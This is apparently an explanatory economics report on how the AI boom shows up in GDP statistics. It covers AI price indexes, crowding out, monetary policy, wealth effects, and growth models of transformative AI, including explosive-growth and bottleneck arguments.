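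Most AI output is an intermediate input, so a lower price index for AI doesn't automatically raise GDP. If the software designer's $25 of AI access counts as 16 times as much AI, the provider's real output rises, but the designer's real inputs rise by the same amount. GDP increases only if the designer makes more or better programs and BEA records the gain.

Korinek and McKelvey therefore give only an upper bound. If all the quality improvements had passed directly into final products, they would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim the true effect was anywhere near this large, and they say errors in measuring AI are probably not yet large enough to change headline GDP materially.

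The bound also depends heavily on the averaging formula. AI GDP was about 0.35 percent of the economy in 2024, so growth of 2,658 percent adds about 9 percentage points to economic growth at 2024 prices. It adds less than 1 point at 2025 prices, because AI had become so much cheaper. The Fisher formula, which averages the two results, gives about 5 points. Subtracting the roughly half a point that comes from higher spending alone leaves close to the published 4. When a sector's output grows almost 28-fold in one year, averaging the two sets of prices is a convention and doesn't measure what the extra output was worth.

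### From benchmark scores to economic value

The 94 percent price fall also rests on the assumption that two models with similar benchmark scores are equally useful. New small models can match the scores of older, larger ones at a much lower price. If the small model does worse at real work than the larger one, part of the measured price fall reflects lower quality.

The value of more AI also depends on what customers can do with it. Suppose an insurer pays $6 million a year for a model to process all its claims. If the price falls by 94 percent, the same work costs $360,000 and the insurer can save $5.64 million. If it instead keeps spending $6 million, the index records about 16 times as much AI output. But the insurer has no more claims to process, so the extra output goes to less valuable uses. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain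 and that people may use powerful models for simple tasks.

OpenRouter's prices may not be typical either. Carollo and colleagues note that such marketplaces tend to serve sophisticated, intensive users. Those users can switch to the cheapest model each week, but a bank that has built its systems around one provider can't easily do that.

Bontadini and colleagues tracked the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026 and found a much slower fall. The posted price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year, and the price adjusted for capability fell by 38.5 percent. Their sample has only 21 models, and they estimate the trend from 19 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted decline is 14 to 56 percent a year.

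The next table applies different price indexes to the 142 percent increase in AI computing spending that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025.

| Price index | Price change per year | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, computer investment (year to first quarter of 2026) | +5% | 131% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, posted token price | −24.5% | 221% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | −38.5% | 294% |
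| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | −94% | About 3,750% |

The two studies differ so much partly because they follow different products. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price for a fixed level of performance, whereas Bontadini and colleagues track the best models at the time, which stay expensive because each new one replaces the last. Bontadini and colleagues also leave out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because they regard its price as a one-time shock from a new competitor. It cost $1.37 per million tokens, compared with $45 for GPT-4 at launch.

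Their quality adjustment depends on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. They divide each model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI set that scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so dividing by the score counts GPT-5 as only 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same improvement would count as 67 percent. The 38.5 percent figure therefore can't be taken as a measure of how much more useful the models became.

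The true rate for a typical customer probably lies between the two estimates, but they are too far apart to establish whether real AI output is growing by hundreds or thousands of percent a year. A better index would measure the cost of finished work, such as a correctly processed claim, including the time people spend checking it.

BEA may soon have to choose a price index. By late November 2026, it had not published its experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, though it still listed them as planned for that year. (BEA now calls this the "SI economy" because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) BEA can put off the choice if it publishes only nominal figures. If it also publishes real growth, the result will depend mostly on how it adjusts prices for quality.

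### When AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI prices may eventually fall more slowly. Today, buyers mostly compare a model with other models, so each cheaper competitor pushes prices down. If AI could do most of a worker's job, buyers would compare its price with the worker's wage. A provider whose model did work that people are paid $50 an hour to do could charge far more than its computing costs and still attract customers.

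That would also require computing to be scarce. If providers had plenty of spare capacity, they would undercut one another until the price was close to cost, however high the wage. The memory shortage shows that capacity can run short. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that falling prices might offset less of the growth in AI output in future, because computing is getting more expensive and business use is growing fast.

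If AI prices were stable, growth in AI output would raise revenue and show up in nominal GDP without any quality adjustment. If AI output only doubled every year from its 2025 level of $250 billion, AI GDP would rise by about 0.8 percent of the American economy in the first year and 1.6 percent in the second. Total GDP would rise by less if displaced workers took time to find other jobs. Korinek and McKelvey warn that this growth could appear abruptly in headline statistics, which makes the price of AI a possible early signal.

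## What would growth have been without the AI boom?

Better price indexes would make estimates of AI investment's contribution to growth more accurate, but that contribution would still be an accounting share. The causal effect of the boom is the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the boom. Nobody can observe the second figure, and subtracting AI investment from actual GDP is a poor way to estimate it.

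Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports that investment in computers and communication equipment rose at a 61 percent rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell at a 17 percent rate. The subtraction behind the headline is correct, but it shows what would have happened without AI only if companies would not have bought more trucks or machine tools in that case.

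The $100 data center in the earlier example uses $60 of imported servers and $40 of American work. Without the project, the imports would disappear too, so the direct loss to GDP is at most $40. The full loss depends on whether the builders would have had other work. If they would have been idle, GDP loses their $40 of output and the further output their spending would have generated. Suppose people spend a third of any extra income on American products. Then the $40 leads to another $13 of output, then $4 and so on, for a total of $60. If the builders would have put up apartments instead, GDP loses almost nothing.

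| Measure | Effect of the data center on GDP |
|---|---|
| Gross contribution | $100 |
| Net contribution | $40 |
| Causal effect if the builders would have been idle | $60 |
| Causal effect if they would have built something else | About $0 |

None of these figures includes what the data center later helps to produce.

### What the boom takes from other spending

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle looked for this kind of displacement, known as crowding out, in a note that Axios summarized in *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They put AI investment at about $600 billion in 2026. Contractors' gross margins are more than twice as high on data centers as on non-tech projects, which draws workers and machinery away from other building. Baker also cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, though deportations have contributed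 to the shortage.

AI companies also compete with other companies to borrow money. Rindels and Mericle estimate that AI companies' borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion, less than 2 cents for every dollar of AI investment. A small effect is consistent with the minutes of the July 2026 meeting of the Federal Reserve (2026), which record that lenders were charging the largest cloud companies a growing premium over other highly rated borrowers, so some of the cost was falling on the AI companies.

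Monetary policy could have a much larger effect. If AI spending pushes demand beyond what the economy can produce, inflation rises and the Fed raises interest rates until other spending falls. If the Fed offset the extra demand perfectly, the boom would change what the economy produces but not its total output.

The Fed raised rates in September 2026. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, cited a strengthening economy, above-target inflation and geopolitical "hot spots", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). By late October, almost all officials expected to raise rates further. Most of them blamed energy prices, but many also said that AI demand was raising the prices of consumer technology, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026).

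In a commentary that Lichtenberg quotes, Paul Donovan of the bank UBS argued that the Fed has little influence over AI demand, so it could offset that demand only by reducing spending in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) shows that business investment kept rising while the Fed raised rates in 2022 and 2023, which is some precedent for this. If the Fed did try to offset AI demand, home buyers and small businesses would be hurt most.

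The offset can also consist of rate cuts that the Fed doesn't make. The economist Neil Dutta argued in Fortune (August 2025) that AI announcements were lifting share prices, which loosened financial conditions and gave the Fed a reason to keep rates higher. The Fed did cut rates later that year, so any offset in 2025 was probably partial.

### Why were housing and other investment so weak?

Housing investment fell in six of the seven quarters from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six straight quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. AI may have displaced the other investment, or that investment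 might have fallen anyway.

The timing suggests that AI wasn't the main cause of the declines in housing. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in the year to October 2026, mostly in the last two months. Five of the six declines came before the second quarter of 2026, so that increase can't explain them. Mortgage rates were already high because of the Fed's fight against post-pandemic inflation, and many buyers couldn't afford the prices.

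Economists also disagree about why rates rose. Baker describes a general view that AI accounts for most of the increase of about 1 percentage point in the ten-year Treasury yield, but suggests that the yield may have risen because investors expect the Fed to keep its policy rate higher. The two explanations overlap if AI is one reason for the higher policy rate. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, attributes the rise in yields in spring 2026 to the war in Iran and worries about government debt.

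The decline in other business investment began before the large tariff increases of April 2025, so tariffs can't have started it. Knightley points out that construction of technology facilities other than data centers fell as the CHIPS Act, a 2022 subsidy program for semiconductor factories, wound down. Tariffs may have prolonged the weakness. BIS estimates that the American companies most affected absorbed about two-thirds of the extra cost through lower profits, which left them with less to invest. But the average tariff settled at about 10 percent, far below the more than 25 percent announced at the peak.

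*A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that investment in industrial equipment grew at a 24.7 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026. AI spending was also surging, so this growth is hard to reconcile with AI severely crowding out other investment, although some of the equipment may have been electrical gear for data centers.

In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) compare countries by how well prepared they were for AI in 2023. Business investment has since grown faster in the better-prepared countries. Total investment is also higher there, so the researchers infer that AI hasn't displaced housing or public investment. This is weak evidence about the United States, because well-prepared countries differ in many other ways and few have a building boom as large as the American one.

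AI probably caused only a minority of the weakness up to mid-2026, mainly by competing for builders. Its share has probably grown since then, because AI is now one of the Fed's reasons for raising rates. In the 2027 scenarios in Conor Sen's *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (2026), mortgage rates stay around 7.5 percent if the boom continues at full strength and fall to the mid-6s if AI companies have moderate trouble raising money.

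### Spending from stock-market gains

The boom also adds spending that no measure of AI investment includes. Share prices have risen sharply, and households spend part of the gain. Knightley estimates this wealth effect from the increase in households' financial assets, which went from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar:

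$33 trillion × 0.015 ≈ $500 billion

$500 billion ÷ 14 quarters ≈ $36 billion a quarter, or $144 billion a year

$144 billion ÷ GDP of about $33 trillion ≈ 0.44 percent

Knightley treats the $500 billion as a single total, spread evenly over the period. Extra spending that stays at $36 billion a quarter raises the level of GDP but adds nothing to growth after the first quarter. Economists more often take such a figure to mean that each extra dollar of wealth raises annual spending by 1.5 cents. On that reading, annual spending is now $500 billion higher than in late 2022. It has risen by about $144 billion a year, which adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

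The 1.5 cents is a reasonable assumption. Knightley cites a Fed paper which found that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The top fifth hold 72 percent of all wealth, so if gains were divided in the same proportion, the average would be 2.7 cents. To get 1.5, about 90 percent of the gains would have to go to the top fifth. That is plausible for shares, because the wealthiest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of them, according to Horwich. Still, Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed, whom Horwich interviewed, uses 3 cents.

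The $33 trillion is harder to defend, because it includes bank deposits, bonds and new savings. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute think tank, puts households' total holdings of corporate shares at about $40 trillion. If those holdings rose by 90 percent to reach that total, in line with the S&P 500, the gain was about $19 trillion. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms' share of American stock-market value rose from 24 to 40 percent between 2022 and 2025. Combined with the 90 percent rise, that implies AI firms accounted for nearly 60 percent of the gain, or about $11 trillion.

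| Extra wealth since late 2022 | Points of growth a year at 1.5 cents | At 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $33 trillion (all financial assets) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $19 trillion (all shares) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $11 trillion (shares of AI firms) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row best matches the question, but it is rough because AI firms' shares would have risen somewhat without the boom, and AI has also lifted the shares of some other companies.

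A higher estimate comes from Bigot and Espic (2026), whose work Chinn describes in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). They attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, or about two-thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth. But they count all increases in wealth, whatever the cause.

A crash would do more damage than never having had the boom, because workers and lenders would have little time to adjust. Bivens calculates that a fall in share prices of about a quarter would cost households $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 1.5 to 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 0.5 to 0.9 percent of GDP. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) describes a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit lower global growth by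 0.4 percent.

### What happened when capital goods got cheaper

In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fed staff Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) examine how earlier technology booms affected the whole economy. They treat the AI boom as an "investment-specific technology shock", an advance that makes capital goods cheaper and better but helps only companies that buy the new equipment. They use a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, with American data from 1993 to 2019. To identify the shocks, they assume that nothing else permanently changes the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods.

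After a typical shock, investment rises by about 2 percent over the first year and output gradually rises by about 0.5 percent. Import prices rise by about 1 percent. The deficit on the current account, which covers trade and cross-border income, widens by about 0.2 percent of GDP for several quarters.

The estimated rise in output is roughly three times what the accounting method would give. Fixed investment is about 18 percent of GDP, so a 2 percent rise is a gross contribution of 0.36 percent of GDP. Subtracting the 0.2 percent for the wider deficit leaves a net contribution of 0.16 percent. Most of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from supply, because total factor productivity also rises by about half a percent.

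The wider current-account deficit also reduces crowding out. It means that the country borrows more from abroad, so American savers don't have to finance the whole boom by lending less to home builders and other companies. Imports such as servers made in Taiwan make the boom's accounting contribution to growth smaller, but producing them doesn't take workers away from American factories.

The AI boom may not follow the historical pattern. Fiori and colleagues identify the shock by falling prices for capital goods, but computer prices have been rising because chips are scarce. If companies are paying more for equipment in the hope of future profits, the usual productivity gain may come late or not at all. Fiori and colleagues also warn that the deficit could last longer this time, because about 90 percent of high-tech equipment is imported and companies plan to keep spending more.

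### Estimates from full economic models

A full model would calculate GDP with and without the boom while letting wages, interest rates and trade adjust. No published estimate does quite that for 2025 and 2026. Oxford Economics' *US Digital Tech Investment Could Drive Stronger GDP Growth* comes close for 2026. It forecasts 2.3 percent growth if technology investment stops increasing and about 3 percent if it surges as in the 1990s. But the difference of about 0.7 points measures the effect of a further surge, because the slower forecast still includes the level of AI investment that companies had already reached.

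*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backward from the spending plans of five large technology companies. It calculates that the AI sector's productivity must rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment expected for 2027. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and further advances of the same size would raise the total to as much as 58 points. The model assumes that the companies' expectations are correct. It also assumes that investors around the world supply as much capital as companies want at a fixed rate of return, so AI investment can't crowd out other investment by raising borrowing costs.

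Theory alone doesn't settle whether extra AI capital speeds up or slows down growth. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) breaks down its effect on the growth of an economy's total capital stock. The extra capital raises output, but households consume part of the gain, and a larger stock needs more investment to keep growing at the same rate. The stock therefore grows faster only if the productivity gain outweighs these two effects.

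### The gap in slack and at full employment

AI investment's net contribution to growth in 2025 was about 0.3 percentage points by the higher import-adjusted estimates. If the economy had plenty of idle workers, spending by builders and suppliers might raise that to 0.45, as in the data center example. Adding 0.1 to 0.3 points for the wealth effect gives a causal effect of roughly 0.55 to 0.75 points. This is less than the gross contribution of equipment and software, which averaged about 0.85 points over the year's four quarters. Without the boom, growth would then have been about 1.3 or 1.4 percent instead of 2.

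If the economy were at full employment and the Fed offset all the extra demand, the boom's causal effect on growth would be close to zero until AI made the economy more productive. The net contribution would then overstate that effect by about 0.3 points, and the gross contribution would overstate it by about 0.85 points. Growth without the boom would still have been about 2 percent.

2025 probably fell between these cases, since the Fed was cutting rates but builders were already scarce in places. By late 2026, the economy looked much closer to full employment. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest since 1969, and core inflation was about 3.1 percent. Most Fed officials had already said in June that growth was exceeding the economy's potential, partly because of AI investment, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC MINUTES* (2026).

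But potential output may be rising too. *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that overheating and an increase in capacity can look identical in the data for years. If capacity is growing, the Fed has less demand to offset, and more of the boom's contribution is a real gain. In August 2026, McKay judged that AI had so far raised demand more than capacity.

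## What would transformative AI do to the national accounts?

In most growth models, AI that raised capacity enough to transform the economy would make real GDP grow several times faster than it does now and give owners of capital a rising share of income. Economists disagree about how much work AI would have to automate before this happened. Some argue that real GDP might not reflect the transformation at all.

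### How fast is explosive growth?

US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as roughly ten times the rate typical of today's frontier economies, or about 20 percent a year for the United States. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also uses a threshold of 20 percent. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use 30 percent for the world economy, which is also ten times its normal rate of about 3 percent. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth, in just under four years at 20 percent and in about two and a half years at 30 percent.

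Growth never came near 20 percent during the Industrial Revolution, so a change of the same importance could fall short of these numerical thresholds. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) sets no number and defines transformative AI as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time.

Many forecasts give the level of GDP instead of its growth rate, which makes them easy to misread. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) cites one estimate that AI could make US GDP 20 to 45 percent larger after ten years. Even the top of that range would add less than 4 percentage points to annual growth. The report also cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of 45 percent *annual* growth if AI could do every human task.

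The Council also says that AI investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025, and suggests that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates in the table. Those come from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. But an annualized 1.3 percent for half a year makes GDP only about 0.65 percent larger. The Council's figure also measures spending on data centers, whereas Acemoglu estimates what companies will gain from using AI.

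### How machines could make growth explode

Today, companies need both workers and machines, and extra machines are worth less and less if nobody is available to run them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what happens if machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Output is then

*Y* = *A* × *K*

where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is what each machine produces in a year. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year, then

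growth of output = growth of *A* + *s* × *A* − *d*

Suppose *s* is 20 percent, *d* is 5 percent and a dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) uses similar values for today's economy. If *A* stays constant, output grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or only 3 percent a year. If *A* rises by 10 percent a year, growth starts at 13 percent and passes 30 percent after about 12 years, because better machines also build their successors faster. For explosive growth, machines therefore have to reproduce quickly or keep improving, as well as replace workers.

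Limited natural resources could slow growth from transformative AI. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which 5 percent of income goes to land and other fixed resources and the rest goes to machines. Long-run growth is then the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year. If machines received only a third of income, as in the conventional model, the same progress would produce growth of 1.5 percent.

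Automated research adds a second loop, in which more output pays for more computing, which speeds up research, which raises output again. Trammell and Korinek summarize a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which this loop makes growth accelerate without limit if

*ξ* ÷ (1 − *α*) > *β*

Here *α* is how strongly output responds to extra capital, *ξ* is how strongly the pace of research responds to it, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *α* is one-third, the left side is 1.5 times *ξ*. If automation raises *α* to 0.9, the left side rises to ten times *ξ*, so growth can explode before machines do everything.

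Automating research alone might do much less. If production still needs people, the response of research to extra effort has to outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find for the effect to be large. The ratio of the first to the second would need to exceed 1, but Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of only about one-third for the whole economy. The ratio is around 5 for semiconductors and also above 1 for software efficiency. AI could therefore speed up its own development enormously while the rest of the economy grew at a fairly ordinary pace.

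Even then, growth could rise for a while as companies put more computing into research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They find that many objections lack an estimate of how much growth a given constraint would still allow. But they warn that forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

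### Why automating most tasks may not be enough

Charles Jones, who helped to build the 2019 model, is also a leading proponent of the view that bottlenecks will slow growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Work consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit the rest.

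How much they limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that AI can automate tasks that account for 20 percent of costs. If output in each group of tasks is set to 1 today, total output *Y* follows from

1 ÷ *Y* = 0.2 ÷ (output of automated tasks) + 0.8 ÷ (output of other tasks)

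Today both outputs are 1, so *Y* is 1. If AI makes output unlimited in the automated tasks, which make up a fifth of the economy, the first term drops to zero and *Y* rises by only 25 percent, to 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

Jones and Tonetti's general formula is

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *share automated*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity. The next table uses it to show how many times larger total output becomes.

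| Share of costs automated | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 33% (roughly all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the gains from automation come late. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, raising the share of tasks automated from 98 to 99 percent doubles output, as much as automating the first 50 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

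The formula understates the gains in one respect because it assumes that nothing else changes. If the workers and equipment from the automated 20 percent moved to the remaining tasks, output there could rise by 25 percent too. Total output would then increase by about 56 percent (1.25 × 1.25). Trammell and Korinek's version of the 2019 model includes this reallocation. With it, automating 95 percent of tasks would raise output 400-fold instead of 20-fold.

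Growth can be very fast for a time despite bottlenecks. A 20-fold increase means growth of 35 percent a year if it takes ten years, or about 6 percent a year if it takes fifty. In both cases, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

How quickly AI spreads from task to task therefore matters as much as where it stops. Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds, using an elasticity of 0.3. If machines improve relative to workers as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. It then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

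In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not some tasks always require humans, so GDP data from those years would be of little help in predicting a growth explosion. The simulations are preliminary and depend on estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over.

The elasticity is uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but notes that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. At 1 or higher, no task is essential, and unlimited output in even one task would make total output unlimited. Nearly all the evidence also comes from technologies that could do only some kinds of work.

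The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth when machines can do everything, and Acemoglu's low estimate covers only ten years. He estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over that period. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Neither estimate is for an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, so they aren't evidence about how such an economy would grow.

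### What the accounts might record by 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, translate different assumptions about AI into national accounts figures. The table shows their results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
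| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total factor productivity growth, percent a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Net return on capital, percent a year | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 30 percent of all tasks and more than doubles productivity on them. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects as transformative, yet growth is below the 20 and 30 percent thresholds. Labor's share of income would fall by a quarter before growth reached either threshold.

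Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with any of them. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so growth could be faster than in their extreme case.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus asked which statistics would change if the economy were approaching a "singularity". He uses the term for a point after which rapid progress in computing makes growth across the whole economy rise sharply.

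Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that those with falling relative prices tended slightly to lose spending share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Cheaper information products could instead raise total growth if households bought so many more of them that spending on them rose, because the fastest-improving products would then gain weight in GDP. Spending on a small group of information products did rise as their prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent pattern among them.

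His other tests concern production. In his model, growth explodes if companies can easily replace labor with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. In one simulation, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent.

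The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has adopted three of the six production tests and added its own indicators. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the Lab's readings as of July 1, 2026.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
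| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity rises in ways that official data miss | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

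The distant dates come from extending past trends. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would bring it to 80 percent around 2100. But growth in Nordhaus's model is far from linear, so these dates are of little use for predicting when a sudden acceleration might begin.

The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because in theory it could rise or fall. It would rise if companies built up equipment before that equipment raised output much. But in the equation *Y* = *A* × *K*, the ratio is 1 ÷ *A*, so it falls as machines become more productive.

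Of the Lab's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four show mild evidence of transformation and two show strong evidence. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It compares recent data with a scenario in which each series stopped trending in 2010 and only fluctuated around its level. Readings above the 80th percentile count as mild evidence and those above the 95th as strong, so a series that continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence.

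That appears to be true of both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The Lab says each "continues its historical upward trend". Both trends began long before modern AI, and Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to measurement problems and housing.

Capital's share of income could also stay flat even if AI is transformative. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation, it stays at around 36 or 37 percent while growth accelerates, because automating more tasks raises the share and cheaper machines lower it.

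A more direct measure is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work, as the explosive-growth models require. The Lab finds that the share is flat or slightly falling. This evidence against an explosion already being under way is stronger than the evidence for one from the rising capital share, though it doesn't rule out a later start.

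### Could GDP miss a transformation?

All these thresholds assume that real GDP would reflect the change. Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author, disputes this in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in each product's quantity, weighted by the product's share of spending. If people spend little on the products whose quantities grow fastest, total growth can stay moderate.

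In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The supply of performances grows by only 1 percent a year once it is established, but people already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When music makes up half of spending, real GDP grows by 3 percent. When it makes up 90 percent, growth is 1.4 percent. People have as much food as before and music as well, yet growth is slower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

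This differs from an ordinary bottleneck because it can happen even if machines do all the work. Automation might make every existing product abundant and also create new ones that are scarce at first. Trammell gives the example of *The Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can now read online for free, while readers spend their money on new books. If new products kept appearing, each could eventually become almost free without GDP growth ever accelerating.

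Falling prices alone have a weaker effect. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* imagines automated factories very cheaply making a drug that gives everyone a century of perfect health, and concludes that the drug would count for almost nothing in global GDP. That is true of spending on the drug, but real GDP would include much of the gain if the drug started out expensive and then became cheap. In the earlier case of unlimited output in a fifth of tasks, spending on those tasks falls to zero, but total output remains 25 percent higher. GDP misses far more of the gain if the drug is cheap from the start, because there is no earlier price to compare.

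Free services cause a similar problem. Suppose a household that pays an accountant $200 a year switches to a free AI model that does the job equally well. If the household spends the $200 on something else, GDP stays about the same. If it works less instead, GDP falls, although the household has the same tax advice and more leisure. Economists could correct for this by asking people how much they would accept to give up a free service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add such estimates to its tracker.

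AI that businesses buy is mostly an intermediate input, so even output growth as fast as Korinek and McKelvey estimate needn't raise GDP much.

Trammell still considers enormous GDP growth a natural central case if machines can do everything. But he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, good governance or "the human touch", will permanently limit GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. He adds to this the chance that growth stays low even under full automation, and so thinks growth is about as likely to peak below ten times today's rate as above it.

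These probabilities are personal judgments, and nobody has shown that new products would slow growth by the right amount to hide a transformation. But the argument does show that moderate GDP growth couldn't prove that AI had changed little, so forecasts of AI's capabilities and of GDP need separate probabilities.

### Could growth surge without one?

High growth is also weak evidence if it doesn't last. US GDP grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Trammell avoids such false alarms by counting a growth rate as a peak only if it lasts long enough for the economy to grow about tenfold. At 30 percent a year, that takes nearly nine years, so anyone using this test could confirm a transformation only long after it began.

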